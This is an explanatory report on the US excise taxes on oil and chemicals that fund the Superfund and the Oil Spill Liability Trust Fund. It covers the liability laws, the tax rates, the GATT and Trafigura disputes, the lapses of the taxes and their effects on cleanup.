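# Industry Excise Taxes for the Superfund and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund

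## The two cleanup funds and the liability laws behind them

The United States has two federal funds that pay for cleaning up pollution when the polluter does not. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Hazardous Substance Superfund, usually called "the Superfund," which covers places contaminated with toxic chemicals. The Coast Guard runs the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which covers oil that reaches navigable waters or their shorelines. Much of the money in both has come from excise taxes, which are taxes on particular goods or activities, on the oil and chemical industries. A refinery, for example, owes a set number of cents on every barrel of crude oil it receives.

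Both accounts are trust funds, which in the federal budget are accounts whose receipts the law sets aside for a stated purpose. The tax for oil spills, for example, is reserved for oil spills. Congress can change the purpose, and it has moved $3.7 billion to highways from a related trust fund for leaking underground fuel tanks, under provisions now in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*.

Each fund backs up a liability law that determines who owes the money. That person or firm, the "responsible party," is supposed to pay first, and the fund pays when the party is missing, insolvent or slow to act.

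### Love Canal and the law of 1980

By the late 1970s Congress had passed laws on clean air, clean water and the handling of hazardous waste, but no federal law assigned responsibility for cleaning up waste already in the ground. This gap drew national attention at Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. According to the EPA's *Superfund's 40th Anniversary*, residents learned that 22,000 tons of chemical waste, buried about thirty years earlier, had begun to seep into their backyards and basements. The groundwater contained more than 80 industrial chemicals, including dioxin. Relocating the families cost $17 million, according to SUNY Geneseo's *Love Canal*, and lawmakers used the publicity to push for a law that would make polluters pay.

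At another site, a Kentucky dump that became known as Valley of the Drums, barrels of waste lay in heaps across several acres. Financial History (2019) credits that site with the images that shocked the public, because the contamination at Love Canal was all underground and the place looked like any other suburb.

Congress responded in December 1980 with the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, or CERCLA. A good short guide to it is the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025), the work of Congress's own nonpartisan research staff. The law makes four groups liable for a contaminated site:

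- whoever owns or operates it now;
- whoever owned or operated it when the waste went in;
- whoever arranged for the disposal, which usually means the business that generated the waste;
- any transporter who picked the site.

Courts have read this liability very broadly. It is strict, so a firm can owe money without having been negligent. It is joint and several, so the government can collect the whole bill from one responsible party, which must then pursue the others for their shares. It is also retroactive, so it covers dumping before 1980, although liability for harm to natural resources covers only releases after the law took effect. There are few defenses. A party is not liable if the release was caused solely by an act of God, an act of war, or a third party with whom it had no contract, but in the third-party case it must also show that it took due care.

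The EPA can order a responsible party to do the cleanup, or do the work itself with Superfund money and then sue to recover the money. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a party that fails to carry out an order without sufficient cause may owe punitive damages of one to three times what the fund spent as a result, in addition to the cost itself. Where the EPA can find no responsible party, or the party cannot pay, the Superfund pays what the Congressional Research Service calls the "orphan share."

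Cleanups often combine Superfund money with work by responsible parties. The Superfund financed the cleanup at Valley of the Drums, where the owner's death in 1977 had left title to the land unclear. He had run the site since 1967 without the proper permits. But the chronology in the EPA's *Fifth Five-Year Review Report for A.L. Taylor (Valley of Drums)* (2013) also lists voluntary work by some responsible parties and a later consent decree (a court-approved settlement) between them and the agency. At Love Canal, Occidental Chemical, a solvent company, signed a consent order in 1989 to store and destroy the wastes, according to an EPA press release from that June.

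### The Exxon Valdez and the law of 1990

CERCLA excludes petroleum. Other laws cover it, but they were weak in the 1980s. On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil.

The polluter was known and able to pay, since Exxon was one of the largest companies in the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023) puts the cleanup at about $2 billion and the damage to natural resources at another $1 billion, in 1990 dollars. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* identifies two problems that the spill exposed: the federal government lacked ready money to respond, and federal law compensated only a narrow range of losses. The government also had to wait to recover its own costs. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that agencies had spent almost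 $154 million on the spill by June 1990, of which about $123 million had been repaid or was being processed for repayment.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2019), Congress created the fund in 1986 but did not authorize anyone to use it. The tax meant to fill it was also delayed because a triggering condition in the law had not been met. The tax began in January 1990, and the Oil Pollution Act opened the fund for use that August.

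Under the 1990 act, liability for a spill is again strict and joint and several. It covers the cost of removing the oil and damages including harm to natural resources, property damage, lost profits and lost tax revenue. The act caps what a responsible party owes under it for a single spill, and the cap depends on the type of vessel or facility. The cap does not apply if gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill, or if the party fails to report the spill or cooperate with the cleanup.

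A fishing business that loses a season's income to a spill must normally send its claim to the responsible party first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* (2010). If that party denies liability or has not paid within 90 days, the business can either sue or take the claim to the fund, where it must prove the loss and show that the spill caused it. The government then tries to recover from the responsible party what the fund has paid. Federal responders can draw on the fund immediately, so cleanup can begin before anyone settles who is at fault.

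A responsible party that has spent more than its liability cap may also ask the oil fund to reimburse the difference. The fund therefore gives even solvent oil companies some protection from the cost of their own spills.

### What liability cannot reach

Even with liability laws this strict, funds are needed because a court can only take what a defendant has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, which weakens the threat of liability. A waste hauler worth $500,000 that leaves behind a $20 million cleanup can lose only $500,000, and the other $19.5 million falls on neighbors, taxpayers or a fund. The hauler also has little financial reason to spend money on avoiding that part of the harm, and a fund that pays the bill afterwards does not, by itself, change this.

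A firm that has dissolved is the extreme case, because nobody is left to sue. Long delays make this more likely, since companies close and owners die in the meantime. At Love Canal, three decades passed between the burial of the waste and the public alarm.

Joint and several liability considerably reduces the cleanup costs that fall on the public. If five firms used a dump and four have since gone bankrupt, the government can still pursue the fifth for the full cost, though this may be hard on that firm. The rule works only if the government can connect at least one solvent firm to the site.

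The government often cannot recover the cost of an oil spill from the polluter. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*, federal responders cannot identify a source or a responsible party in nearly half of spills. Many of the onshore facilities that leak are abandoned or uninsured, and costs above a party's liability cap are generally unrecoverable. The same page puts recoveries in recent years at roughly $7 million to $14 million annually. That is small for a fund with a balance in the billions, but it is a poor measure of how well liability works overall because it excludes cleanups that responsible parties pay for themselves.

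### When to collect the money

A government can collect for this kind of harm in advance by taxing an activity that might cause it. It can also wait until the harm occurs and then charge either the firm that caused it, as liability does, or the whole industry. American law charges the industry for nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, once the damage exceeds the plant's insurance, the operators of the other large reactors owe a share as well.

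Each choice has a weakness. Money collected in advance is available immediately, but someone has to guess how much will be needed, and many of those who pay will never harm anybody. Liability makes the firm that caused the harm pay, but only if it still exists and has the money. Charging the industry afterwards requires no guess about the size of the loss, but the money arrives late, and competitors who did nothing wrong have to pay at what may be a bad time for the whole industry.

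Three taxes now raise money in advance for the two funds. The feedstock tax on basic chemicals and the Superfund petroleum tax go to the Superfund, and a separate oil spill tax goes to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people have described the Superfund taxes as an insurance plan for the public against polluters who go bankrupt.

The description suits the oil spill tax well, since receipts from one year build up a balance for spills in later years. It suits the Superfund less well, because much of the contamination that worried Congress in 1980 was already in the ground. A chemical company that paid the feedstock tax in 1981 might have been paying to clean up waste that another company had buried around 1950. For sites like that, the tax charged the industry after the harm had occurred, though nobody yet knew which sites would need the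 money or how much each would cost. The Superfund has always used the same account to clean up old contamination and to save for future disasters.

The companies that send in the tax do not necessarily bear it. Economists use the word "incidence" for who ends up poorer because of a tax. If refineries recover a tax of ten cents a barrel by charging more for gasoline, the incidence is on drivers.

### The funds' other income

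Taxes are only part of what the funds receive. The table sets out the sources for each.

| Source | Superfund | Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Excise taxes | Feedstock tax and Superfund petroleum tax | Oil spill tax |
| Cost recoveries from responsible parties | Yes | Yes |
| Fines and penalties | Yes, including punitive damages | Yes |
| Interest on the balance | Yes | Yes |
| General revenue | Yes, in large amounts | No regular transfers |
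| Other | Settlement money for particular sites; a tax on corporate income until the end of 1995 | Balances of older oil pollution funds |

The big difference between the two funds is general revenue, meaning ordinary federal taxes. For the Superfund, it began as a supplement, with Congress authorizing $250 million a year from 1987 to 1995. After the Superfund taxes lapsed, the last of the tax money was gone by the end of fiscal year 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025), and general revenue funded most of the program until the taxes returned in 2022 and 2023. Taxpayers at large therefore paid most of the cost of the orphan sites for those two decades. Recoveries helped a little, because the EPA can use money recovered from one site's polluter to clean up another site that has no one to pay.

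The oil fund has relied far more on the industry and on polluters. Between fiscal years 2007 and 2018, the oil spill tax brought in $5.67 billion, penalties $2.13 billion, recoveries from responsible parties $1.28 billion, and interest $362 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The tax supplied about 60 percent of the total. Almost all of the penalty money came after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, so penalties are not a dependable source. Interest has become a dependable source, and in fiscal year 2024 alone it came to $362 million, as much as in those twelve years combined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The older pollution funds contributed over $550 million, but the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* reports that they have nothing left to transfer.

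An agency usually needs an annual appropriation, which is Congress's permission to spend a stated sum that year, before it can spend money from a trust fund. For most of the Superfund's history, the EPA could not spend the tax receipts until that year's spending act set the amount. A provision enacted in December 2022 lets the EPA spend Superfund tax receipts from the previous year without a further vote. The oil fund has long had standing permission for some spending, because spills need a response before Congress can pass a budget. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit at $150 million a year for federal response, claims and natural resource damages. Other spending from the oil fund, such as for enforcement of the 1990 act and research on spills, still needs an annual appropriation.

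## What is taxed, at what rates, and how the rates were set

The feedstock tax is set in dollars per ton, and the Superfund petroleum tax and the oil spill tax are set in cents per barrel. A company multiplies its quantity by the rate to get the tax it owes. The amount does not depend on how carefully the company handles its waste or how often it has spilled oil.

### The 42 chemicals

The feedstock tax covers 42 chemicals named in the tax code. Factories turn them into a wide range of other products, and according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress chose them because taxing a few basic ingredients was an efficient way to tax chemical production. In July 1980, a Senate committee reported that more than 43,000 chemical substances were in commercial production (reprinted in Needham and Menefee, *Superfund*, 1983), so taxing each one would have been a large undertaking.

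Eleven of the 42 taxed chemicals are petrochemicals, such as benzene and ethylene. The other 31 are inorganic, including toxic metals, strong acids and bulk chemicals such as chlorine. According to the IRS FAQ *Superfund chemical excise taxes* (2022), the company that makes or imports a listed chemical owes the tax when it sells or uses it. Chemicals sold for export are exempt.

The table gives the rates for some of the 42 taxed chemicals. The older figures come from *United States* (1987), a panel report under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade. Congress doubled every rate, effective July 2022.

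| Chemical | Dollars per ton until 1995 | Dollars per ton since July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene, ethylene, butane | 4.87 | 9.74 |
| Mercury, arsenic, nickel | 4.45 | 8.90 |
| Methane | 3.44 | 6.88 |
| Chlorine | 2.70 | 5.40 |
| Ammonia | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Sulfuric acid | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Potassium hydroxide | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Consumer prices also roughly doubled between 1995 and 2022, so the increase did little more than restore the rates' real value when they lapsed. The law does not adjust the rates for inflation, so their real value will fall again.

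### Imported substances

In 1986 Congress added a matching tax on imported substances. The importer owes the feedstock tax that would have applied to the listed chemicals used to make the product. Without this tax, plastic made abroad from benzene would enter the United States untaxed, while American plastic would carry the tax on its ingredients.

The IRS sets the tax on nylon 6, a common plastic and fiber, at $14.77 a ton from January 2026. This is higher than the rate on any of the 42 taxed chemicals because making a ton of nylon 6 requires at least a ton and a half of taxed ingredients.

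The government can add a substance to the list if taxed chemicals make up more than 20 percent, by weight or by value, of the materials used to produce it. The law that revived the tax lowered this threshold from 50 percent. The list began with 50 substances in 1986 and had reached 151 by June 2022. In January 2026 the IRS added about 60 more, many of them synthetic rubbers.

Some of the pressure to lengthen the list comes from American exporters. Anyone with an interest can petition the IRS to add a substance, and once it is listed, a firm that exports it can reclaim the feedstock tax on its ingredients.

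To calculate the tax, the importer has to know what went into the product, which may be a supplier's trade secret. An importer that does not do the calculation owes the rate the IRS has published for that substance or, if there is none, 10 percent of the product's value, up from 5 percent under the 1986 law. On a plastic worth $1,500 a ton, the 10 percent rate would come to $150 a ton, while the ordinary calculation might give $10 or $15.

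### Oil by the barrel

A refinery's operator owes tax on crude oil when the refinery receives it. Importers owe it on gasoline and other petroleum products they bring into the country. A company that uses or exports American crude before anyone has paid the tax on it owes the same amount per 42-gallon barrel.

The Superfund petroleum tax and the oil spill tax are legally a single charge under section 4611 of the tax code, which adds together a rate for each fund. The combined rate for 2026 would have been 27 cents, but the 9-cent oil spill part expired on December 31, 2025. The IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) therefore told companies to pay 18 cents.

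| Period | Superfund petroleum tax (cents per barrel) | Oil spill tax (cents per barrel) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 act until September 1985 | 0.79 | None |
| October 1985 to December 1986 | None | None |
| January 1987 to December 1989 | 8.2 on crude received at U.S. refineries; 11.7 on imports | None |
| 1990 to 1994 | 9.7 | 5 |
| 1995 | 9.7 | None |
| 1996 to early 2006 | None | None |
| 2006 to 2008 | None | 5 |
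| 2009 to 2016 | None | 8 |
| 2017 and 2018 | None | 9 |
| 2019 | None | None |
| 2020 to 2022 | None | 9 |
| 2023 | 16.4 | 9 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 16.4, adjusted for inflation | 9 |
| 2026 | 18 | None |

The inflation adjustment in section 4611 of the U.S. Code applies only to the Superfund rate. The oil spill rate stays the same unless Congress changes it.

The 1980 rate was 0.79 cents a barrel. *Financing Superfund* (Carlson and Bausell, 1987), a law review article, gives it as $0.79, which is a hundred times too high. The 1986 amendment that raised the rate struck the words "of 0.79 cent a barrel" from section 4611. Mexico's complaint about the new rate, which also appeared as GATT's *United States* (1987), reprints that amendment.

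Arithmetic also supports a rate of 0.79 cents a barrel rather than 79 cents. Under the 1980 act, the taxes would have ended early if the petroleum and feedstock taxes had together raised $1.38 billion. Americans were using about 16.4 million barrels of oil a day in the mid-1980s. At 79 cents a barrel, the tax would have raised that amount from oil alone in less than four months, whereas at 0.79 cents it would have raised about $47 million in a year.

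The increase from 0.79 cents to 8.2 and 11.7 cents was a compromise between the House, which had voted for 11.9 cents, and the Senate, which had voted to keep the old rate. Neither new rate seems to measure the harm that oil does, especially since the Superfund does not clean up oil. The Congressional Research Service describes a looser connection between oil and the Superfund, in that petrochemicals come from crude oil and Congress regarded them as a common source of contamination.

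### Two taxes that no longer exist

From 1987 to 1995 the Superfund also received money from a tax on corporate income. Companies owed 0.12 percent of their "alternative minimum taxable income" (income under a parallel set of tax rules that allow fewer deductions) above $2 million a year. A company with $102 million of such income owed $120,000. The tax applied whether or not a company handled anything hazardous, so a bank paid on the same terms as a chemical manufacturer. Congress formally repealed the expired tax in 2014.

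The other was a waste-end tax, a tax on hazardous waste itself. In the 1980 act, Congress charged disposal facilities $2.13 per dry ton of hazardous waste that they received from October 1983 onward and that would remain at the facility after it closed. The money went into a separate trust fund for closed disposal sites. The tax had raised less than $5.9 million by the end of September 1984, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Superfund Revenue Act of 1985* (1985). The authority to collect it expired at the end of September 1985.

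### Where the feedstock rates came from

According to Carlson and Bausell, who cite a 1984 EPA study, the feedstock tax rate for each chemical was initially based on an estimate of how much of the country's hazardous waste came from it. These estimates were used as a proxy for the mix of chemicals at the sites that the Superfund would have to clean up. Congress then adjusted some of the rates to avoid harming particular industries.

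By this logic, the tax on a chemical that produced 10 percent of the waste would raise 10 percent of the money. If all the taxes together had to raise $200 million a year and factories made 5 million tons of that chemical a year, its rate would be $4 a ton.

The GATT panel's report gives a different rule, under which each rate was the lower of a fixed ceiling and 2 percent of the chemical's wholesale price in 1980. The ceiling was $4.87 a ton for petrochemicals and $4.45 for inorganic chemicals. Chlorine's rate of $2.70 was below the ceiling, which implies a price of $135 a ton. Without the 2 percent limit, the tax on chlorine would have been $4.45 a ton, or 3.3 percent of its price.

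These accounts are compatible if the waste estimates guided the overall division of the burden and the ceilings then set most of the individual rates. The ceilings seem to have mattered a great deal. Ten of the eleven petrochemicals were taxed at exactly $4.87 by 1995, though xylene had been at $10.13 until 1992, and nine of the inorganic chemicals were taxed at exactly $4.45. So many different chemicals are unlikely to have produced the same amount of waste per ton.

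Toxicity seems to have had little influence on the rates. The tax on a ton of butane, a cigarette lighter fuel, is higher than the tax on a ton of mercury or arsenic.

Congress apparently knew that the list was rough. The 1980 act required the president to report within four years on possible changes, including whether the Superfund's actual spending justified exempting copper, lead, zinc oxide and the feedstocks for fertilizer, or taxing them more heavily. It also called for a study of taxes that would account for the risk from each substance and how companies handled it. But the 1986 law left most of the rates alone, and the 2021 law doubled all of them, so the differences between chemicals still rest largely on estimates and prices from about 1980.

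The rates vary only by chemical, so two companies that make chlorine both owe $5.40 a ton, even if only one of them has a history of contamination.

### What two plants would owe

A refinery that receives 200,000 barrels of crude oil a day, or 73 million a year, owes $13.14 million a year for the Superfund at 18 cents a barrel. If Congress brought back the oil spill tax at 9 cents a barrel, the refinery would owe another $6.57 million, for a total of $19.71 million.

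These sums are large, but they add little to what the refinery spends on oil. With crude at $60 a barrel, it would spend $4.38 billion a year, and an 18-cent tax would add 0.3 percent to that.

The tax on ethylene is $9.74 a ton, so a plant that makes a million tons a year owes $9.74 million. If it made a million tons of sulfuric acid instead, it would owe $520,000. The plant could cut its bill by making less or by switching to a chemical with a lower rate, but not by installing better storage tanks.

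### The trade dispute over imports

In 1987 Canada, Mexico and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, challenged the new petroleum rates under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The United States was charging 11.7 cents a barrel on imports and 8.2 cents on domestic crude, and GATT members had promised not to tax one another's goods more heavily than similar goods of their own.

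The United States argued that a gap of 3.5 cents was too small to matter. Oil prices moved by about 30 cents in a single trading day, and it estimated that the gap would reduce demand by only about 900 barrels a day. The complaining governments replied that the extra charge on imports came to more than $61 million a year, and asked why the United States wanted the charge if it had no effect.

The panel ruled against the United States and refused to consider how much the difference between the import and domestic tax rates had affected trade. In its view, the promise not to tax imports more heavily than domestic goods protected fair conditions of competition, and a government could break it without reducing imports at all. A high tax on all oil might hurt foreign producers more than a tiny tax on foreign oil alone, but only the tiny tax would violate the rule. The United States could comply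 by raising the domestic rate, lowering the import rate or choosing a new common rate.

GATT's governing council adopted the ruling on June 17, 1987, according to *GATT Council Adopts Panel Report on U.S. Superfund Levies* (Raghavan, 1987). By September 1988, the United States was offering to negotiate compensation, and the EEC was asking for permission to retaliate over an estimated $7.5 million in damage, according to the trade news service SUNS (1988). Congress did not set a common rate of 9.7 cents until December 1989.

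The dispute over the matching tax on imported substances was about the purpose of the Superfund taxes. The EEC saw the feedstock tax as a charge for pollution. Any pollution from making plastic in a European factory stays in Europe, so the EEC saw no reason for its producers to help pay for cleaning up American waste sites. It also objected to the exemption for American exports, since making a chemical in Texas pollutes Texas even if the chemical is sold abroad.

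The United States answered that the taxes were mainly meant to raise revenue, not to change how companies behaved. As evidence, it cited the tax on corporate income, which polluters and non-polluters both paid. It added that some imported chemicals can pollute after they arrive, when someone throws them away. The EEC did not think this applied to many of the listed products, such as polystyrene, which it said can go out with the household trash.

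The panel allowed the tax without ruling on the parties' arguments about pollution. GATT's rules let a country impose a charge on imports to match a domestic tax on a product, whatever the purpose of that tax. If the tax was on an ingredient, the charge had to be based on that ingredient. The treaty's drafters had given the example of a government that taxes alcohol, which may charge for the alcohol in imported perfume but may not base the charge on the perfume's value.

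By that standard, the penalty for importers who did not supply information was a problem because it was a percentage of the whole product's value. The panel let it stand because the Treasury could set substitute rates and the United States said it would probably never apply the penalty. Congress doubled the penalty in 2021, but the IRS now publishes a long list of rates for imported substances, which makes importers much less likely to face it.

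### Tax, fee or premium

The United States told the GATT panel that the Superfund taxes were meant to raise revenue. In a later case about the oil spill tax, it argued that the charge was more like an insurance premium.

A tax is usually defined as a compulsory payment that is "unrequited," meaning that the taxpayer's benefits are not normally in proportion to what it pays. *Environmental Taxation in the United States* (Milne 2011) takes this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A user fee, by contrast, pays for a particular service, such as entry to a public park, and should roughly match the payer's use of that service.

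An insurer normally bases a premium on the customer's expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. For example, two companies might each ship 10 million barrels of oil a year, one with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $50 million spill and the other with a 1-in-100 chance. Their expected losses are $50,000 and $500,000 a year, so an insurer would charge the riskier company about ten times as much. Under a tax of 9 cents a barrel, each company would owe $900,000.

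The difference between a tax and a user fee matters in American law because the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports. The Supreme Court allows user fees on exports, and it decides whether a charge is a tax or a fee by how it works, regardless of what Congress calls it. In 1876 the Court upheld a charge for stamps on tobacco packages bound for export. The stamps exempted the tobacco from a domestic tax, and their price did not depend on how much a package held. In 1998 the Court struck down a harbor charge of 0.125 percent of the value of export cargo, because cargo value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbor.

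Trafigura Trading, a commodities trader, exported about 50 million barrels of American crude between 2014 and 2017. It paid about $4.2 million in oil spill tax and sued for a refund. In March 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company two to one. Judge Ho's lead opinion in *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022) found that the charge was a tax.

The government had argued that exporters were in effect paying a premium for the cap on liability for oil spills, because a company that exports more oil creates more risk and pays more. Ho did not decide whether this comparison worked, because the oil fund also pays for things that benefit society but that no exporter receives in return, such as restoring damaged natural resources and giving research grants to universities.

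Judge James Graves dissented. He thought the charge on every barrel was much like the old charge on every package of tobacco, and that exporters clearly benefited from a fund that helped deal with the results of their own business. He also thought the court was ruling too soon, since Trafigura had not shown that the charge was out of line with the benefits, and he would have sent the case back to the trial court. Ho replied that making an industry pay for the harm it causes is a reasonable policy, and that many taxes do this.

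The ruling applies only to exports, so refineries and importers still owe the tax on their oil whenever it is in force. The third judge agreed with the result but did not join Ho's opinion, so, as Graves noted, its reasoning is not binding precedent. In October 2022 the Department of Justice (2022) told Congress that it would not appeal to the Supreme Court but would keep defending the tax in other parts of the country. It also offered to help write a version of the tax that would avoid the constitutional problem.

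The insurance comparison, which the court left open, is partly right because reimbursement above the liability cap is valuable protection. Milne describes the fund as "in effect" a risk pool that the industry pays for. But refineries, importers and exporters pay the tax, while the cap protects whoever is responsible for the vessel or facility that spills, so a shipping company that has never paid the tax can still benefit. Trafigura said that exporters were not covered, though Graves thought they could be, as owners of the oil.

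The feedstock tax is further from insurance. A chemical company that has paid it for decades owes just as much for a contaminated site as one that has never paid it. Milne describes the link between what the Superfund taxes cover and the pollution they pay to clean up as a rough "guilt by association" proxy. Of the three labels, "tax" fits both funds' charges best, because neither the price nor the benefit depends much on the particular company.

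### The oil that escapes the tax

Oil sands are deposits of sand soaked in a thick, tar-like form of petroleum. The largest are in Canada, and companies turn the petroleum into a crude oil that refineries can use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IRS concluded in 2011 that this crude is not subject to the oil spill tax, which applies to "crude oil" as the tax code defines it. The Oil Pollution Act defines oil much more broadly, as oil "of any kind or in any form," so the fund pays to clean up oil-sands crude even though companies paid no tax on it.

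The uncertainty goes back at least to the trade dispute of 1987, when Canada worried that the United States would tax Canadian products made from synthetic petroleum but not similar American ones. The United States replied that the 1986 law did not deal with the question, and that later legislation or regulations could settle it. The panel did not address it.

Section 4611 applies the two funds' combined rate to the same oil, so crude that falls outside the definition is not subject to the Superfund petroleum tax either. The 200,000-barrel refinery's tax bill for 2026 would drop from $13.14 million to $6.57 million if half of its crude came from oil sands.

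The fund loses nothing in the end on a spill of untaxed oil if the responsible party repays the fund, so the Congressional Research Service expects such spills to have little effect on it unless the government cannot recover its costs. The stronger objection is that it is unfair for a refinery that buys Texas crude to pay the tax when a competitor that buys oil-sands crude does not, since a pipeline can leak either one into a river. In 2025 members of Congress introduced several bills to tax oil-sands crude like any other.

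## How the taxes lapsed and returned

The oil spill tax has expired four times and the Superfund taxes twice. Each time, Congress did not extend the end date it had written into the law. The Superfund taxes first lapsed for fifteen months in 1985 and 1986, while Congress negotiated the amendments that raised the petroleum rate. The table covers the lapses since then.

| Date | Superfund taxes | Oil spill tax |
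|---|---|---|
| End of 1994 | | Expires |
| End of 1995 | Both expire, along with the tax on corporate income | |
| 2006 | | Returns under the Energy Policy Act of 2005 |
| January and February 2018 | | Lapses for two months |
| 2019 | | Lapses for the whole year |
| January 2020 | | Returns under a government spending law |
| July 2022 | Feedstock tax returns, until the end of 2031, under the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act | |
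| January 2023 | Petroleum tax returns, with no end date, under the Inflation Reduction Act | |
| End of 2025 | | Expires |

Argus Media, an energy news service, reported the early 2018 gap in the oil spill tax in *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* (2019). The Congressional Research Service omits the gap from its history of the tax.

General revenue became the Superfund's largest source of income in fiscal 2001, two years before the tax money ran out, according to GAO's *Superfund* (2015), a study of funding and cleanup from fiscal 1999 to 2013. The oil fund went eleven years without a tax, and its balance had fallen to $485 million by fiscal 2006.

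### Why Congress let the taxes end

A tax with an end date expires unless Congress passes a bill to extend it. Opponents therefore only have to block a bill, which is much easier than passing one. The law also used to tie the feedstock tax to the Superfund petroleum tax, so both ended together. The 2021 infrastructure law removed that link, so the two now have different end dates.

In 1995 the Superfund taxes were part of a larger argument about CERCLA. Many Republicans, who had just won control of Congress, wanted to cut back retroactive liability and did not want to renew the taxes without that change. The Clinton administration wanted to keep most of the liability system. Chemical and oil companies complained, among other things, that a firm could pay for its own cleanup and then pay the tax as well. Neither side got a reform bill through, and the taxes expired on schedule.

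According to the Congressional Research Service, the debate over the next quarter century was about how much money was needed for sites without a solvent responsible party and who could fairly be asked to pay it. Supporters of the taxes thought companies should contribute while they still had money, since some would later go bankrupt. Critics objected that a company owed the taxes even if it had never released anything hazardous.

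The reserves built up by the taxes also made them harder to defend and made it easier for Congress not to renew them. No cleanup had to stop on January 1, 1996, because the Superfund still had years of tax receipts to spend. The oil fund held $6.7 billion when its tax lapsed at the end of 2018, and $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024, the year before Congress had to decide on the latest extension.

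Congress has usually brought the taxes back as part of a much larger law. The oil spill tax returned in an energy bill in 2005, and Congress raised it in the bank rescue of 2008. Later extensions came in budget and spending laws. The Superfund taxes returned in an infrastructure law and a climate and health care law. The taxes probably appeal to Congress partly because money paid into a trust fund counts as federal revenue. A tax on oil can therefore help offset, on paper, the cost of other programs, even though the law reserves the money for cleanup.

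The government does not normally recover the revenue it misses during a lapse. In January 2019, Argus Media put the loss from the oil spill tax at more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million over the year. A tax specialist at the accounting firm KPMG told the news service that Congress was very unlikely to renew the tax retroactively. Refiners and importers usually pass the tax on to their customers, and a refinery cannot easily charge them more for gasoline it has already sold.

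### What happened to cleanup

The EPA keeps a National Priorities List of the most seriously contaminated sites in the country. In 2013 about 39 million people, or 13 percent of the population, lived within three miles of a nonfederal site on the list.

GAO found that after the Superfund taxes ended, Congress's annual appropriation for the program fell from about $2 billion in fiscal 1999 to about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2013, in constant 2013 dollars. Without adjusting for inflation, the appropriation fell from $1.5 billion to $1.1 billion, so inflation accounts for more than a third of the constant-dollar drop. Spending from these appropriations on long-term cleanup at nonfederal sites fell from about $0.7 billion to $0.4 billion, in 2013 dollars.

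The EPA pays for work already underway before it starts new projects, because stopping halfway can let a site become contaminated again, and removing equipment and bringing it back is expensive. When money is short, new projects wait. A panel of EPA staff ranks them, mainly by the danger to people and the environment, and the agency funds as many as it thinks it can afford.

Over the fifteen years, the EPA delayed 94 new projects for lack of money, about a third of those it considered. The numbers varied a great deal from year to year:

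| Fiscal year | Projects ready to start | Projects funded | Where the money stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 20 | 4 | Some tax money still in the fund |
| 2003 | 21 | 9 | Last of the tax money spent |
| 2007 | 19 | 19 | Mostly general revenue |
| 2009 and 2010 | 44 | 44 | Extra $600 million from the economic stimulus law |
| 2012 | 21 | 0 | Most stimulus money spent |
| 2013 | 30 | 8 | Further decline in appropriations |

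The stimulus years are the best evidence that a lack of money was delaying projects. Congress added $600 million in 2009, and the EPA started every project that was ready that year and the next. In 2012, 21 projects went unfunded. Funding them would have cost about $117 million that year, roughly a tenth of the program's appropriation, although many would have needed more in later years.

Delays can also make a cleanup more expensive. EPA officials told GAO that groundwater contaminants can spread in the meantime, so the agency has to survey the site again and change the cleanup design.

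It is harder to say how much of this resulted from the end of the taxes. In those years, the EPA could not spend tax receipts without an appropriation, so Congress set the program's funding whatever the source. Congress could have used general revenue to keep funding level, and it could have cut funding while the taxes were still in force. The taxes do not easily explain some of the years in the table. Most projects went unfunded in 2001, when the account still held tax money, and all of them received funding in 2007, four years after that money ran out.

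GAO began its study in 1999, more than three years after the taxes expired, and the study has no figures from before the lapse for comparison.

The record on finished work is even harder to interpret. The EPA calls a site "construction complete" when the physical work is done, immediate threats are gone and long-term threats are under control. The number of nonfederal sites reaching that stage each year fell 84 percent, from 80 in fiscal 1999 to 13 in fiscal 2013. A site may need several cleanup projects, and the number of projects completed fell 37 percent.

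The number of sites completed each year fell partly because fewer were left to complete. The pool of unfinished sites shrank from 630 to 428, but the share completed each year also fell, from about 13 percent to 3 percent. At the 1999 rate, 54 sites would have been completed in 2013, so the smaller pool explains 26 of the 67-site drop in annual completions.

That leaves 41 for everything else, and money is only part of the explanation. Cleanups tended to finish first at the easier sites. Mining sites, which can cover large areas and have many sources of contamination, rose from 10 to 44 of the nonfederal sites on the list. In a typical year the EPA spent about $750,000 on a mining site and about $14,000 on a landfill or other waste management site. The median project took 2.6 years in 1999 and almost four in 2013. EPA officials also blamed staff shortages, bad weather and the discovery of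 new contaminants.

The completion figures include work that responsible parties did themselves, so some of the decline may be unrelated to the federal budget. GAO gave Congress a similar mix of causes in 2025 testimony, including difficult sites, a lack of responsible parties to share the cost, and shortages of money and staff.

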